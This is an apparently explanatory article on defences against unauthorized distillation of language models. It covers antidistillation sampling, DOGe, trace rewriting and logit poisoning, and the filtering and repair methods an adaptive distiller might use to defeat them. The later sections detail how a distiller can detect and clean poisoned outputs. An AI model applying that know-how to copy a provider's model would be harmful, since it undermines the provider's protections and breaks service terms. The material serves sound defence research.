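# Poisoning defences against model distillation, and whether they survive an adversary who adapts

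## Distillation, poisoned outputs and adaptive distillers

Distillation means training one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. But anyone who can send questions to a commercial language model can also store its answers and train a competing model on them, whether or not the terms of service allow it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three rival laboratories of doing this to its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

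One possible response is output poisoning, in which the company that runs the teacher (the provider) alters the text it sends out so that a student trained on it performs worse, while ordinary customers still get a usable service. The party that trains a student without permission (the distiller) may use the text as it is, or it may look for the alterations, remove them, or train in a way that tolerates them. A defence that fails once the distiller adapts in these ways is much less useful than its first test results suggest.

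### Training on a teacher's text

The usual method of distillation is supervised fine-tuning. The distiller sends a set of prompts to the teacher and saves each prompt with its response. The student then trains on the saved responses. At each position in a response, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training adjusts its weights to make the token the teacher wrote more probable. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026), which compares several defences, used this procedure with 10,000 prompts and three passes over the data, far less training than a language model needs when built from scratch.

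A richer version trains the student to match the probabilities the teacher gave to every candidate token, including those it did not pick. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) point out in *Antidistillation is Cheap* that a provider can corrupt those probabilities and still keep the text fluent. But few commercial services still expose them. When the distiller sees only text, the provider has to poison the same text that customers read, which causes most of the difficulty of the subject.

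Reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer, are especially useful training data. In one problem from GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic questions, a man walks his dog for half an hour twice a day and spends a fifth of an hour feeding it, and the task is to find the total time in minutes. The answer alone, 72, gives the student only a number to imitate, while the trace includes the steps of converting the two walks to 60 minutes and the feeding to 12, then adding them. This way of breaking up a problem carries over to other problems.

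How much the traces add depends on what the distiller does next. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a study in which the company trained copies of one pretrained student on either a teacher's exact traces or what users normally see, which is final responses, reasoning summaries and tool use. The copy trained on the exact traces usually did better after fine-tuning. After further training, it led only at the largest compute budget tested, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). Hiding the traces therefore makes distillation less effective, but a distiller can still learn a good deal from the visible outputs. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) also found that students gained some capability from the reasoning summaries that commercial models return.

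The provider can show a full trace, a summary or only an answer, and it can change the wording of any of them. It cannot control what happens afterwards or, in Jiang's set-up and the others, observe it. The distiller may delete passages, have another model rewrite them, mix them with other data or train the student further by other means. The provider also does not know which model the distiller is training. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a proxy student, a model that the provider owns and uses as a stand-in. The method shifts the teacher's choice of tokens towards those predicted to harm the proxy, in the hope that the harm carries over to the distiller's student.

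### Poisoning, watermarking and blocking

The term "distillation defence" covers measures with different aims. Poisoning is meant to degrade the student. Watermarking is meant to prove afterwards that copying took place. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that the holder of a secret key can later test for, and it doesn't make the student less capable. Account bans, rate limits and filters on suspicious requests are meant to stop the queries, so that the distiller never gets the text.

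Poisoning should be judged by the student's performance, a watermark by its rates of missed copies and false accusations, and blocking by how much text still gets out. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new measures had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%, though it called the evidence early. That figure measures blocking, and doesn't show how good a student the remaining 1 to 10% would produce. Ngo and Chattopadhyay classify watermarks as "detection", which is common in the literature but slightly confusing, because the same word is also used for identifying a distiller's account and for finding poison in a response.

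Summaries of reasoning make each response less informative without making it wrong, so they don't fit any of these aims neatly. Researchers often test them alongside poisoning because they also change what the student trains on.

The term "poisoning" comes from research on attacks in which an outsider corrupts the data that a developer trains on, as ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* describes. Output poisoning reverses the roles, since the defender corrupts the data and the intruder trains on it. Savani and colleagues place their method within the older research, but its findings do not transfer directly. ITPro cites a joint study in which 250 tampered documents were enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) in a language model, whereas a provider wants to cause a general loss of skill. The provider can alter every response it sends,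 while an ordinary poisoner slips a few documents into a mass of clean ones. But the distiller has chosen the source deliberately and has every reason to suspect it. The provider must also keep its responses useful to customers, a constraint that an ordinary poisoner need not face.

### Passive and adaptive distillers

A passive distiller, which Jiang calls the "naive attacker", queries each prompt once and trains on every response unchanged. According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026), the tests published alongside defences that alter outputs had all assumed a distiller close to this one.

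An adaptive distiller changes how it collects data, cleans it or trains on it in response to a possible defence. It can ask a question again when the answer is wrong, or remove gibberish. It can also give more weight to the responses that help the student most, which is the form of adaptation that Allouah and colleagues study. Or it can follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts problems and training favours the attempts that succeed. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a serious distiller would do this routinely, since developers of reasoning models commonly combine fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

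A distiller can do all of this without knowing that a defence exists, since deleting a page of repeated nonsense from a training set is ordinary data cleaning. The passive distiller is therefore the weakest opponent worth testing rather than a typical one, and withstanding it is a very easy test for a defence. As Jiang notes, a defence that fails this test can be discarded, because stronger distillers can only do better.

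"Adaptive" on its own is too vague to test against, however. Libon and colleagues propose to describe a distiller by a triple, written (Q, D, P):

- Q is the query budget, the total number of calls the distiller can make to the teacher.
- D is the data budget, the number of distinct prompts it has.
- P is the interface profile, a description of how it can interact with the service.

Earlier work generally treated Q and D as one number, but they should be separated because they have different limits. D is limited by the work of writing good prompts, and Q by money, rate limits and the risk of a ban. If Q is larger than D, the distiller can ask some questions several times and keep the best responses. If Q is smaller, it has to choose which questions to ask.

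The interface profile covers what the user can send, what the provider does to the model's response, and what the user gets back. Some services let the user write the opening words of the response, a feature known as prefill. The provider may filter the response, limit its length or summarise it, and may return token probabilities or records of tool use as well as text. Each of these features can alter how well a given defence works, and providers change them from one model to the next (Anthropic removed prefill starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6).

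This framework treats everything the distiller does on its own machines as free. Training does cost money, but the simplification is sensible for judging a defence because the provider cannot limit what the distiller does there.

One fully specified distiller has 5,231 prompts, 70% of GSM8K, and can make 5,231 calls, so Q = D. The service accepts a prompt and returns text, with no prefill, no token probabilities and no summariser in between. The teacher is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with about seven billion parameters. The student is Llama-3.2-3B, from a different developer and less than half the size, and the provider's proxy student is Qwen2.5-3B. Libon and colleagues took this configuration from the original test of antidistillation sampling. If Q rises to 10,462, the distiller can ask every question twice. That makes it a stronger opponent, even with the same models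 and prompts, so a result obtained against the weaker distiller does not cover it.

### Measuring protection

A test of poisoning needs to measure both the teacher's and the student's accuracy, usually on the same kind of problem. The student's accuracy can be interpreted only by comparing it with two baselines. The undefended student, trained on clean outputs, shows what distillation would have achieved without poisoning. The untrained student is the distiller's model before it has seen any of the teacher's text.

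Suppose a student scores 30% untrained and 60% after training on the clean outputs of a teacher that scores 90%. Two defences (the numbers are invented) then produce these results:

| | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90% | 60% |
| Defence A | 88% | 40% |
| Defence B | 45% | 40% |

Both defences lower the student's score from 60% to 40%, removing two thirds of the 30 points it stood to gain. Customers lose two correct answers in a hundred under Defence A and half of their correct answers under Defence B. A provider willing to accept Defence B's loss could simply have served a much worse model. A paper that reported only the student's scores would make the two defences look equally good.

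A defender can easily degrade a student by making the teacher much worse. Savani and colleagues used this as their baseline, raising the sampling temperature so that the teacher chose tokens more randomly. The student eventually fell below its untrained accuracy, but by then the teacher's accuracy had dropped to 20%. A poisoning method has to lower the student's accuracy more than this baseline does at the same teacher accuracy, so researchers usually plot student accuracy against teacher accuracy over a range of poisoning strengths.

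Jiang expresses the two sides as ratios. Distillation effectiveness is the defended student's score divided by the undefended student's, so a low value means strong protection. Distillation cost is the fraction of the teacher's score that the defence removes. When Jiang stripped the reasoning from responses and returned only final answers, the student's score on competition mathematics fell from 67.8% to 31.4%, an effectiveness of 0.46. The teacher's fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, a cost of 0.84. The teacher's drop is strange because the procedure was supposed to keep the final answer. The stripping probably lost or garbled many of the answers too. If so, the student was trained partly on broken data, and the experiment is weaker evidence for the value of reasoning traces.

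The effectiveness ratio also leaves out the untrained student's score. A value near 1 can mean that the defence failed, or that distillation added little to begin with. When a student finishes below its untrained score, the ratio overstates the defence's effect, because a distiller who checks will discard the data and keep the original model. Such a distiller loses at most the gain it hoped for and the money it spent.

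Researchers' judgements of how much loss customers would accept differ widely. Libon and colleagues count a setting as high-utility if the teacher keeps at least 70% accuracy on GSM8K, a loss of up to 20 points. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% relative loss would probably keep a provider from deploying a defence. On the stricter view, many of the poisoning strengths that look impressive would be impractical.

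Accuracy can also understate the loss. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) gives examples in which antidistillation sampling made a teacher switch to another language partway through an English problem. A customer reading the reasoning would notice, but a benchmark that marks only the final answer would not detect this. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) therefore counts both the correctness of the answer and the naturalness of the trace as part of the trace's usefulness.

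The loss to users also helps the distiller. If a poisoned teacher gets each question right on half of its attempts, a customer who needs a correct answer will ask twice on average. A distiller can ask as often without standing out, so it is hard to justify testing the defence with a budget below Q = 2D. Libon and colleagues call this the matched-utility budget, and it grows with the strength of the poison.

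### Who moves first

A defence should be judged by the student accuracy the distiller reaches after trying whatever it likes, because the provider has to move first. The provider chooses a defence, tests it on a proxy student and releases the outputs. The distiller can then study this fixed collection of text for months. It can clean the text in several ways, train a small student on each version and keep whichever scores best on held-out problems, all without the provider seeing the trials.

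Allouah and colleagues write this order of moves as a minimax problem, in which one side picks the option that leaves the other's best reply as weak as possible:

$$\min_{\pi_{\text{rel}}}\ \max_{\pi_{\text{eff}}}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,v(x,y)\,]$$

Here v(x, y) is the value to the student of training on response y to prompt x, and the whole expression is the average of that value. The provider chooses π_rel, the distribution of responses it releases, which must stay within a distance ε of the undefended teacher so that customers are still served. The distiller, knowing π_rel, chooses π_eff, the mix of those responses it trains on, which must stay within a distance ρ of π_rel. Both distances are average Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how much one probability distribution differs from another. The distiller is passive when ρ = 0, and a larger ρ lets it concentrate on the more useful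 responses.

This distiller can reweight the text it has but cannot rewrite it or ask for more, so Allouah and colleagues present the leakage they measure as a lower bound.

Moving first can help the provider. Ngo and Chattopadhyay argue that a distiller who discovers the poison only when its student performs poorly has already paid for the data. How much this matters depends on how cautious the distiller is, since one that trains on a small batch before buying the rest would lose little. The provider can also change its defence later, but this doesn't alter the responses the distiller already has.

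## How poisoned outputs weaken a student model

A provider that wants to weaken a student can steer the teacher's choice of tokens during generation, change the teacher's weights beforehand, or rewrite the finished response. Most tests of these methods use mathematics problems and a passive distiller.

### Antidistillation sampling

Savani and colleagues steer the choice of tokens. Their method starts from a downstream loss, ℓ(θ_P), which measures how badly the proxy student with weights θ_P does on a task the provider wants to protect. They compute it as the negative log-probability that the proxy gives to a fixed set of text, such as the solutions in a reasoning benchmark, so the loss is high when the proxy gives that text a low probability.

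Suppose the teacher has written the text x₁:ₜ and has to choose the next token, xₜ₊₁. If the proxy took one training step on this token, with step size η, its weights would become

$$\theta_P^{+}=\theta_P+\eta\,h,$$

where h is the gradient, with respect to the proxy's weights, of the log-probability that the proxy gives to the token. The proxy's downstream loss would change by

$$\Delta(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})=\ell(\theta_P^{+})-\ell(\theta_P).$$

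A positive Δ means that learning to write this token would make the proxy worse at the task. The teacher should therefore favour tokens with a high Δ, as long as they make sense in context. But calculating Δ directly is far too slow, because it takes a separate gradient and a fresh run through the task data for every token in the vocabulary, at every position in the response.

The shortcut comes from treating the training step as very small. Δ divided by η then approaches

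$$\big\langle \nabla\ell(\theta_P),\ h\big\rangle,$$

the inner product of two gradients. It is positive when the change in weights that makes the token more probable also tends to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss, g = ∇ℓ(θ_P), doesn't depend on the token, so the provider can compute it once and store it. The inner product is also the rate at which the token's log-probability changes as the proxy's weights move in the direction g, and the provider can estimate that rate with a finite difference:

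$$\widehat{\Delta}(\cdot\mid x_{1:t})=\frac{\log p(\cdot\mid x_{1:t};\theta_P+\epsilon g)-\log p(\cdot\mid x_{1:t};\theta_P)}{\epsilon}$$

Computing a value for every token in the vocabulary takes two forward passes, or ordinary next-token predictions. One uses the proxy, and the other uses a copy of the proxy with its weights shifted a small distance ε in the direction that makes it worse at the task. A token's value is positive if the shifted copy gives it a higher probability than the proxy does.

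If the distance ε is too small, rounding errors swamp the difference, and if it is too large, the estimate drifts from the true gradient. Savani and colleagues chose 10⁻⁴ but recommend choosing ε separately for each model. They checked the approximation on GPT-2 Large, an older and smaller model, because the exact calculation took too much memory on the others.

The teacher then samples its next token from an adjusted distribution:

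$$x_{t+1}\sim\frac{1}{Z}\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log p(\cdot\mid x_{1:t};\theta_T)+\lambda\,\widehat{\Delta}(\cdot\mid x_{1:t})\Big)$$

θ_T are the teacher's weights, τ is the sampling temperature, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The strength parameter λ sets how much the proxy's estimate affects sampling, and at λ = 0 the teacher samples as usual. The paper's term for Δ̂, "penalty", is confusing because a positive value makes a token more likely.

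For example, at a position with three candidate tokens and a temperature of 1, the rule multiplies each of the teacher's probabilities by e^(λΔ̂) and then rescales the results.

| Token | Teacher's probability | Penalty term | After adjustment, λ = 1 | After adjustment, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | −1 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

For token A at λ = 1, the product is 0.6 × 0.37 = 0.22. B and C give 0.49 and 0.27, and the three add up to 0.99, so rescaling changes little. A was the teacher's most likely token and is now the least likely. B is now the most likely, even though C is more harmful, because the teacher originally gave C a low probability. These original probabilities matter less as λ grows. At λ = 2, a fourth token with an original probability of one in a thousand would be chosen about one time in five if its penalty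 term were 3. Each later token depends on the ones before it, so a few such choices can ruin a whole trace.

In the examples that Savani and colleagues published, the reasoning traces become less coherent as the teacher's score falls. When the teacher scores 82%, its answer to a problem about saving for a wallet is ordinary reasoning with a few stray words near the end. At 71%, its answer to a problem about a painter's sales opens with a jumble of words such as "fiber" and a refusal to help with sales calculations, then gives a full and correct solution. At 28%, the trace has long runs of broken words and repeated Chinese characters. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), which proposes removing important reasoning steps instead, also shows traces from antidistillation sampling that read well for a few sentences and then repeat a single character.

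Teacher accuracy is a better scale than λ for comparing runs, because a value of λ only has meaning within a particular set-up. In these examples λ ranges from about 0.0025 to 0.0065, while Javaheri and colleagues, using the published code with different models, treated 0.03 as low and 0.18 as high.

The original test used the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek teacher, the Qwen proxy and the Llama student that Libon and colleagues later reused, on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. The student ended below its untrained accuracy while the teacher still scored 70%, compared with 20% when the provider only raised the temperature. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* repeated the GSM8K test with the same teacher and student and reported exact scores. At the mildest setting, the teacher scored 89.7% and the student 61.0%. When the teacher scored 78.9%,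 the student scored 50.4%, and when the teacher scored 64.8%, the student scored 38.6%. The provider lost about one point of teacher accuracy for each point it took from the student, which is a poor trade for a commercial service.

In the same tests, generating a batch of responses also took longer (89 seconds, against 26 for the unmodified teacher) and needed almost twice the memory. Tokens per second fell by less than half, so much of the delay must have come from longer responses. The paper's alternative is to train a small adapter in advance to make similar changes to the teacher's scores. With the adapter, a batch took 32 seconds, the teacher scored 79.2% and the student scored 47.3%.

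### Fine-tuning the teacher's last layer

Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, also moved the work into training. The last layer of a language model turns its internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. They froze the rest of the teacher and fine-tuned this layer for 100 steps with a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}-\lambda\cdot\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,P_{\text{proxy}}\big).$$

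The first term is the usual fine-tuning loss and keeps the teacher accurate. The second pushes its token probabilities away from those of a proxy student, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. A mask limits this second term to the reasoning tokens, so that it doesn't act on the final answer. (This λ balances two training losses and has nothing to do with the one above.)

Antidistillation sampling estimates whether a token would hurt performance on a task, whereas DOGe only makes the reasoning unlike what a small model would write. DOGe's target is rougher, because good teaching text is also unlike a small model's writing. In the successful cases, the teacher adds expressions of doubt and redundant checks before reaching a correct answer.

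With a defence trained only on GSM8K, the same DeepSeek teacher reportedly gained 1.5 points on GSM8K and 0.8 on MATH. It lost 2.4 points on ARC, a set of school science questions, and 0.1 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. A Llama-3.2-1B student fell by 12.9 points on GSM8K and 20.8 on MATH, and a Gemma student of similar size fell by 22.7 and 20.4. The Gemma student also lost 39 points on CommonsenseQA, although the defence had never been trained on that kind of question.

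The baseline for the students' drop in performance is less clear. Li and colleagues define it in their text as a student distilled from the undefended teacher, but in the caption to their main results as the unmodified pre-trained student. If the caption is right, the students ended up worse than they started, and the figures don't measure how much they would have learned from clean outputs.

Researchers also disagree about how much DOGe degrades the teacher's responses for users. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, reproduced DOGe with its published settings and found that the teacher became less accurate and often repeated phrases from early in its response. On a five-point scale, a language model judge rated the quality of DOGe's traces 2.40, compared with 4.01 for the originals and 2.71 for traces from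 antidistillation sampling. Li and colleagues had described incoherent reasoning as a rare failure. DOGe seems sensitive to the value of λ, which is 3 × 10⁻⁵ by default. At a third of that value the protection was modest, and at about three times that value both teacher and student scored close to zero, so small differences in set-up could explain the disagreement.

DOGe requires no extra computation to generate a response. Unlike antidistillation sampling, it would also suit a developer that publishes its model's weights. The strength of the poisoning is harder to adjust, since each level needs its own trained layer.

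### Rewriting finished traces

The method that Ma and colleagues propose leaves the teacher as it is. The teacher solves the problem, and a second model rewrites the trace before the user sees it. In the simplest version, the instruction tells the rewriter to make the trace unhelpful for distillation while keeping the correct answer. (They also used rewriting to plant watermarks, which is a separate purpose.)

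They then searched for a better instruction. Over five rounds, a language model proposed candidates based on how earlier ones had scored. To score a candidate, they used it to rewrite the traces for 100 GSM8K problems, fine-tuned three small proxy students on the rewritten traces, and measured how far the students' accuracy fell on 100 other problems. The winning instruction asks for the reasoning in an obscure, formal and densely technical vocabulary, and doesn't mention distillation.

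On GSM8K, with the DeepSeek teacher and the much larger gpt-oss-120b as rewriter, this instruction reduced a Qwen2.5-1.5B student from 74.9% to 13.6%. On MATH the same student fell from 44.2% to 13.7%. The teacher's accuracy rose, because the rewriter corrected some of its mistakes. A provider protecting its best model couldn't count on that, since it has no stronger model to do the correcting. Ma and colleagues also varied the sizes of the two models, with Llama-3.2-3B as the student:

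| Teacher | Rewriter | Teacher accuracy, clean → rewritten | Student accuracy, clean → rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 120B | 88.8% → 91.6% | 57.7% → 8.6% |
| 7B | 20B | 88.8% → 89.3% | 57.7% → 23.6% |
| 7B | 7B | 88.8% → 88.1% | 57.7% → 30.2% |
| 120B | 120B | 93.5% → 93.3% | 54.5% → 19.9% |

In the last two rows, which are the relevant ones for a leading provider, the student still loses about half its accuracy or more, while the teacher loses less than one point. No other method here comes close to that trade-off, at least against a passive distiller. However, the provider has to pay for a second model to process every trace, and the user has to wait until the teacher has finished.

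However, accuracy may not capture the full loss to users, because the instruction is meant to make the reasoning hard for a non-specialist to follow. The judge model rated the rewritten traces almost as highly as the originals (3.83 against 4.01), but jargon may lower a language model's ratings less than it would lower a paying customer's.

It is also unclear why obscure wording does so much damage. Training on the final answers alone left the Qwen student at 6.1% on GSM8K, so it learned only slightly more from the rewritten traces than from bare answers. Both scores are far below the 58.8% that the same base model reached without a teacher, when Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained it on GSM8K's own worked solutions in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*. The 61-point fall therefore overstates the lasting harm, since a distiller who tested the student would keep the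 original model.

When Ma and colleagues asked the teacher itself to solve problems in the obscure style, students trained on its traces did almost as well as those trained on clean ones. The researchers conclude that a model has to reason well first and spoil the text afterwards. But the 7B teacher may simply have followed the instruction poorly.

How the text changes clearly matters more than whether it changes. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) removed the passages in which a model talks to itself and put each partial conclusion before the reasoning that supports it. According to Ma and colleagues, this preserves the meaning better but protects much less. They also tried substituting tokens, using a proxy model's gradients to find the most damaging replacements. That took more computing and harmed students less than the written instructions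 did.

### Poisoning token probabilities

For services that return token probabilities as well as text, Fang and colleagues multiply the teacher's logits (its raw scores for all tokens) by a learned matrix before releasing them. They train the matrix to keep the correct next token probable while changing the direction of the gradient that a stand-in student receives. By the end of training, the altered gradient was about 100 degrees from the original.

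The defence lowered the accuracy of a Qwen2.5-7B teacher on 500 MATH problems from 53.8% to 50.4%. The accuracy of a Qwen2.5-3B student trained by the standard method of matching the teacher's probabilities fell from 50.8% to 44.0%. But the student also trained on the benchmark's correct solutions, and it reached 49.4% when trained on those alone. A distiller who ignored the altered probabilities would therefore lose only 1.4 points compared with distilling from the undefended teacher.

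### Defences that fail against a passive distiller

The methods described so far use changes chosen to harm a student. Simpler defences are built in the hope that any disturbance to the output will help. Jiang tested nine configurations of these, using Qwen3-14B with extended reasoning turned off as the teacher and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student. The training prompts were 30% mathematics, 30% code and 40% general instructions.

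Three configurations paraphrased every response, at increasing strength. Three others replaced a share of the responses with deliberately wrong ones, which the teacher wrote so that the style would match. The rest removed the reasoning or cut responses off at a fixed length. The scores below are percentages for mathematics and code and marks out of ten for chat. The last column shows the average share of its own score that the teacher lost.

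| Defence | Student, maths | Student, code | Student, chat | Cost to teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | – |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0 | 92.7 | 8.08 | 3.0% |
| Moderate paraphrase | 63.4 | 90.9 | 8.24 | 3.4% |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| 5% wrong responses | 66.6 | 91.5 | 7.84 | 1.7% |
| 15% wrong responses | 65.6 | 89.0 | 7.75 | 5.2% |
| 30% wrong responses | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 9.8% |
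| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 31.1% |
| Cut at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| Cut at 1,024 tokens | 67.4 | 89.0 | 8.11 | 1.4% |

Eight of the nine failed to protect any of the three skills to a useful degree. Only removing the reasoning had a large effect, and only on mathematics, where it also ruined the teacher's own score. Many of the smaller differences are probably noise. The code test has 164 problems, so the apparent improvement from 91.5% to 93.9% is a difference of four problems, and a score near 68% on 500 mathematics problems has a standard error of about two points.

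Giving wrong responses is the defence that fails most clearly. When they made up 30% of the data, the teacher lost almost a quarter of its mathematics score and the student lost only 1.2 points, so the defence harmed honest customers much more than the distiller. Chat quality declined steadily as the share of wrong responses rose, but only from 8.20 to 7.63. Similarly, paraphrasing broke enough programs to lower the teacher's code score by 9 to 12%, while the student's score hardly changed.

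Jiang suggests that a rewrite which keeps a response correct and preserves its meaning will also preserve what a student can learn from it. Ma and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, since their rewritten traces kept the right answers and most of their coherence but still lowered students' accuracy. However, Jiang told the paraphraser to keep the content correct and didn't select wording that would harm the student, whereas Ma and colleagues asked for harmful rewrites and then searched for the most harmful wording. The students also differed. Jiang's had already been through instruction training, so it may have had little left to gain from a good teacher or lose from a bad one. But Ma and colleagues also saw accuracy fall in an instruction-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama, so the student's starting ability can't be the whole explanation.

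Jiang's negative result shouldn't count against antidistillation sampling or DOGe, because the study left out defences that alter how the teacher generates text. It does show that a defence can make the service worse for everyone while hardly hindering the distiller.

### What the methods assume

All the targeted methods rely on outputs that harm a proxy also harming a student the provider has never seen. The evidence for this is fairly good among small models. Qwen proxies produced text that harmed Llama and Gemma students, which have different designs and split text into different tokens. Li and colleagues found that adding a second proxy changed their results by less than one point. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* reports much the same trade-off with a 1.5-billion-parameter proxy as with one twice the size.

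The students in the tests that reported strong protection had at most 8 billion parameters, and a rival laboratory would probably train a far larger model. The proxy in antidistillation sampling also stays fixed, so Δ̂ only predicts the effect of one small training step from the proxy's weights. A real student's weights change over many steps, so a token that would have harmed it at the start may have no effect later.

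The provider also has to decide what to protect. Antidistillation sampling needs a dataset for its downstream loss, but a distiller may want the teacher for a different task. Here too, the harm often spread beyond the chosen task. The rewriting instruction that Ma and colleagues found with GSM8K problems also reduced students to near random guessing on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. DOGe gave stronger protection when it trained on varied instructions instead of GSM8K, though the teacher then kept less of its mathematical ability. But none of these three papers tested programming, the skill that was hardest to damage in Jiang's experiments.

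The main results all assume a passive distiller. The poisoned trace about the painter's sales shows how much this assumption may matter. Its nonsense comes at the beginning, so a distiller that deleted the opening would have a complete and correct solution. The adjusted sampling rule also produced that solution, however, so some of the harm may remain in text that looks clean.

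## Detecting and cleaning poisoned outputs

A distiller that suspects poison usually has only the responses to check, because it can't see what the undefended teacher would have written, but the responses are often enough. *Hiding in Plain Sight* points out that when damage is visible, a distiller can filter out the damaged traces or request new ones. The distiller can also repair them. Dropping a trace loses a prompt and requesting a new one uses another call to the teacher, but repair takes only the distiller's own computing.

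### What the distiller can test for

Repetition and unexpected scripts are the easiest signs to check, since neither test needs a clean sample for comparison. Allouah and colleagues flagged any trace that repeated a token more than eight times in a row or contained characters from an unexpected script. These rules flagged only one trace (0.02%) from the undefended DeepSeek teacher on GSM8K, so a distiller can use such a filter routinely.

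How much poison the rules catch depends on the defence. Ngo and Chattopadhyay applied antidistillation sampling and DOGe to a different teacher, Gemma-3-12B, and compared them with their own method, style steering. Style steering makes the teacher write in a distracting style. They measured average length on only 20 problems.

| | No defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Style steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
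| Repetition loops | – | 10.40% | 4.46% | 0.50% |
| Odd or foreign-language tokens | – | 0.19% | 0.74% | 0.04% |
| No final answer | – | 19.48% | 4.91% | 1.03% |
| Average length in tokens | 247 | 512 | 1,465 | 314 |

These rates also vary with the teacher and the strength of the poison. Libon and colleagues used the DeepSeek teacher and found stray words and long repetitions often enough to treat them as typical of antidistillation sampling.

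Length is a useful test for poisoning because poisoned outputs can be unusually long or short. DOGe made responses almost six times as long, while the rewritten traces that Ma and colleagues released are suspiciously short. Allouah and colleagues compared 5,231 of those GSM8K traces with the originals and found that the median length had fallen from 240 words to two. Almost 72% of the rewrites had five words or fewer.

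If the students in the original experiment trained on the same files, the rewriter had mostly deleted the reasoning, and obscure vocabulary had little to do with the result. That would explain why those students did only slightly better than students trained on bare answers. The favourable quality ratings for the rewritten traces came from MATH problems, so they don't establish what happened on GSM8K. A distiller would notice two-word traces immediately but couldn't recover the missing reasoning by cleaning them, because the provider never sent it.

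Perplexity is less reliable. It measures how surprising a text is to a language model that reads it:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 2 means that the model reading the text was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it had to choose between two equally likely ones. A distiller who discards all text above some perplexity threshold can miss poisoned traces, because they don't always score higher than clean ones. When Ma and colleagues scored 150 MATH traces with Llama-3.1-8B, the originals averaged 2.33, antidistillation sampling 2.31 and DOGe 1.42. Repeated text is very easy to predict, so the worst traces can look unusually fluent. Only the deliberately rewritten traces scored higher than the originals, at 3.79.

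A lower threshold would catch many of DOGe's traces, but averaging surprise over the whole response is nearly useless against antidistillation sampling. Its traces contain surprising stray words and predictable long repetitions, which probably cancel out in the average. Scoring short passages separately should work better.

The distiller can also check final answers, and Jiang suggests using external solvers for mathematics and test cases for code. But a correct answer doesn't show that the trace is clean. Many of the corrupted traces that Libon and colleagues published end in the right number, and discarding the ones with wrong answers improved their student only marginally.

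### Why filtering is not enough

Filtering works well when the provider poisons some traces and leaves others alone. Suppose a distiller collects 5,000 traces, 3,000 of them poisoned. A filter that catches 95% of the poisoned traces removes 2,850 and misses 150. If it also wrongly drops 5% of the 2,000 clean traces, 1,900 remain. The distiller keeps 2,050 traces, about 7% of them poisoned. The table also shows a much weaker filter with the same false-alarm rate.

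| | Clean traces | Poisoned traces | Share poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 2,000 | 3,000 | 60% |
| Filter catches 95% | 1,900 | 150 | 7% |
| Filter catches 50% | 1,900 | 1,500 | 44% |

Even the weaker filter might be good enough. Ngo and Chattopadhyay trained students on mixtures in which 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the traces had been steered. Accuracy stayed close to that of a student trained on clean traces when up to 50% were steered, and fell sharply only at 75% and above. The threshold could be lower for a more harmful kind of poison. The better filter discards more than half of the distiller's data, which matters if good prompts are hard to find.

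Filtering cannot recover a clean set of traces if the provider poisons every trace mildly. A filter that catches 95% of 5,000 poisoned traces leaves 250 that are still poisoned, and loosening the filter only adds more poisoned traces. If the filter ranks traces by visible damage, the remaining ones will be milder than average, but not clean. Antidistillation sampling poisons every trace in this way, because it adjusts the teacher's probabilities at every token of every response.

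The measured gains from filtering are correspondingly small. Allouah and colleagues applied their two rules to traces from antidistillation sampling at a strength that left the teacher with 83% accuracy on GSM8K. Removing the flagged traces raised the student's accuracy from about 33% to 35%, compared with 58% for a student trained on the undefended teacher. They also tested their own defence, product-of-experts sampling, which blends the teacher's token probabilities with those of a proxy student. Filtering raised that student's accuracy from about 31% to 37%. Giving more weight to the useful traces recovered far more accuracy.

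Before training students on the output of the three defences they compared, Ngo and Chattopadhyay also removed responses that looped or lacked an answer. Antidistillation sampling and DOGe still harmed the students about as much as style steering did, so a distiller facing this kind of poison needs to repair the traces.

### Repairing the traces

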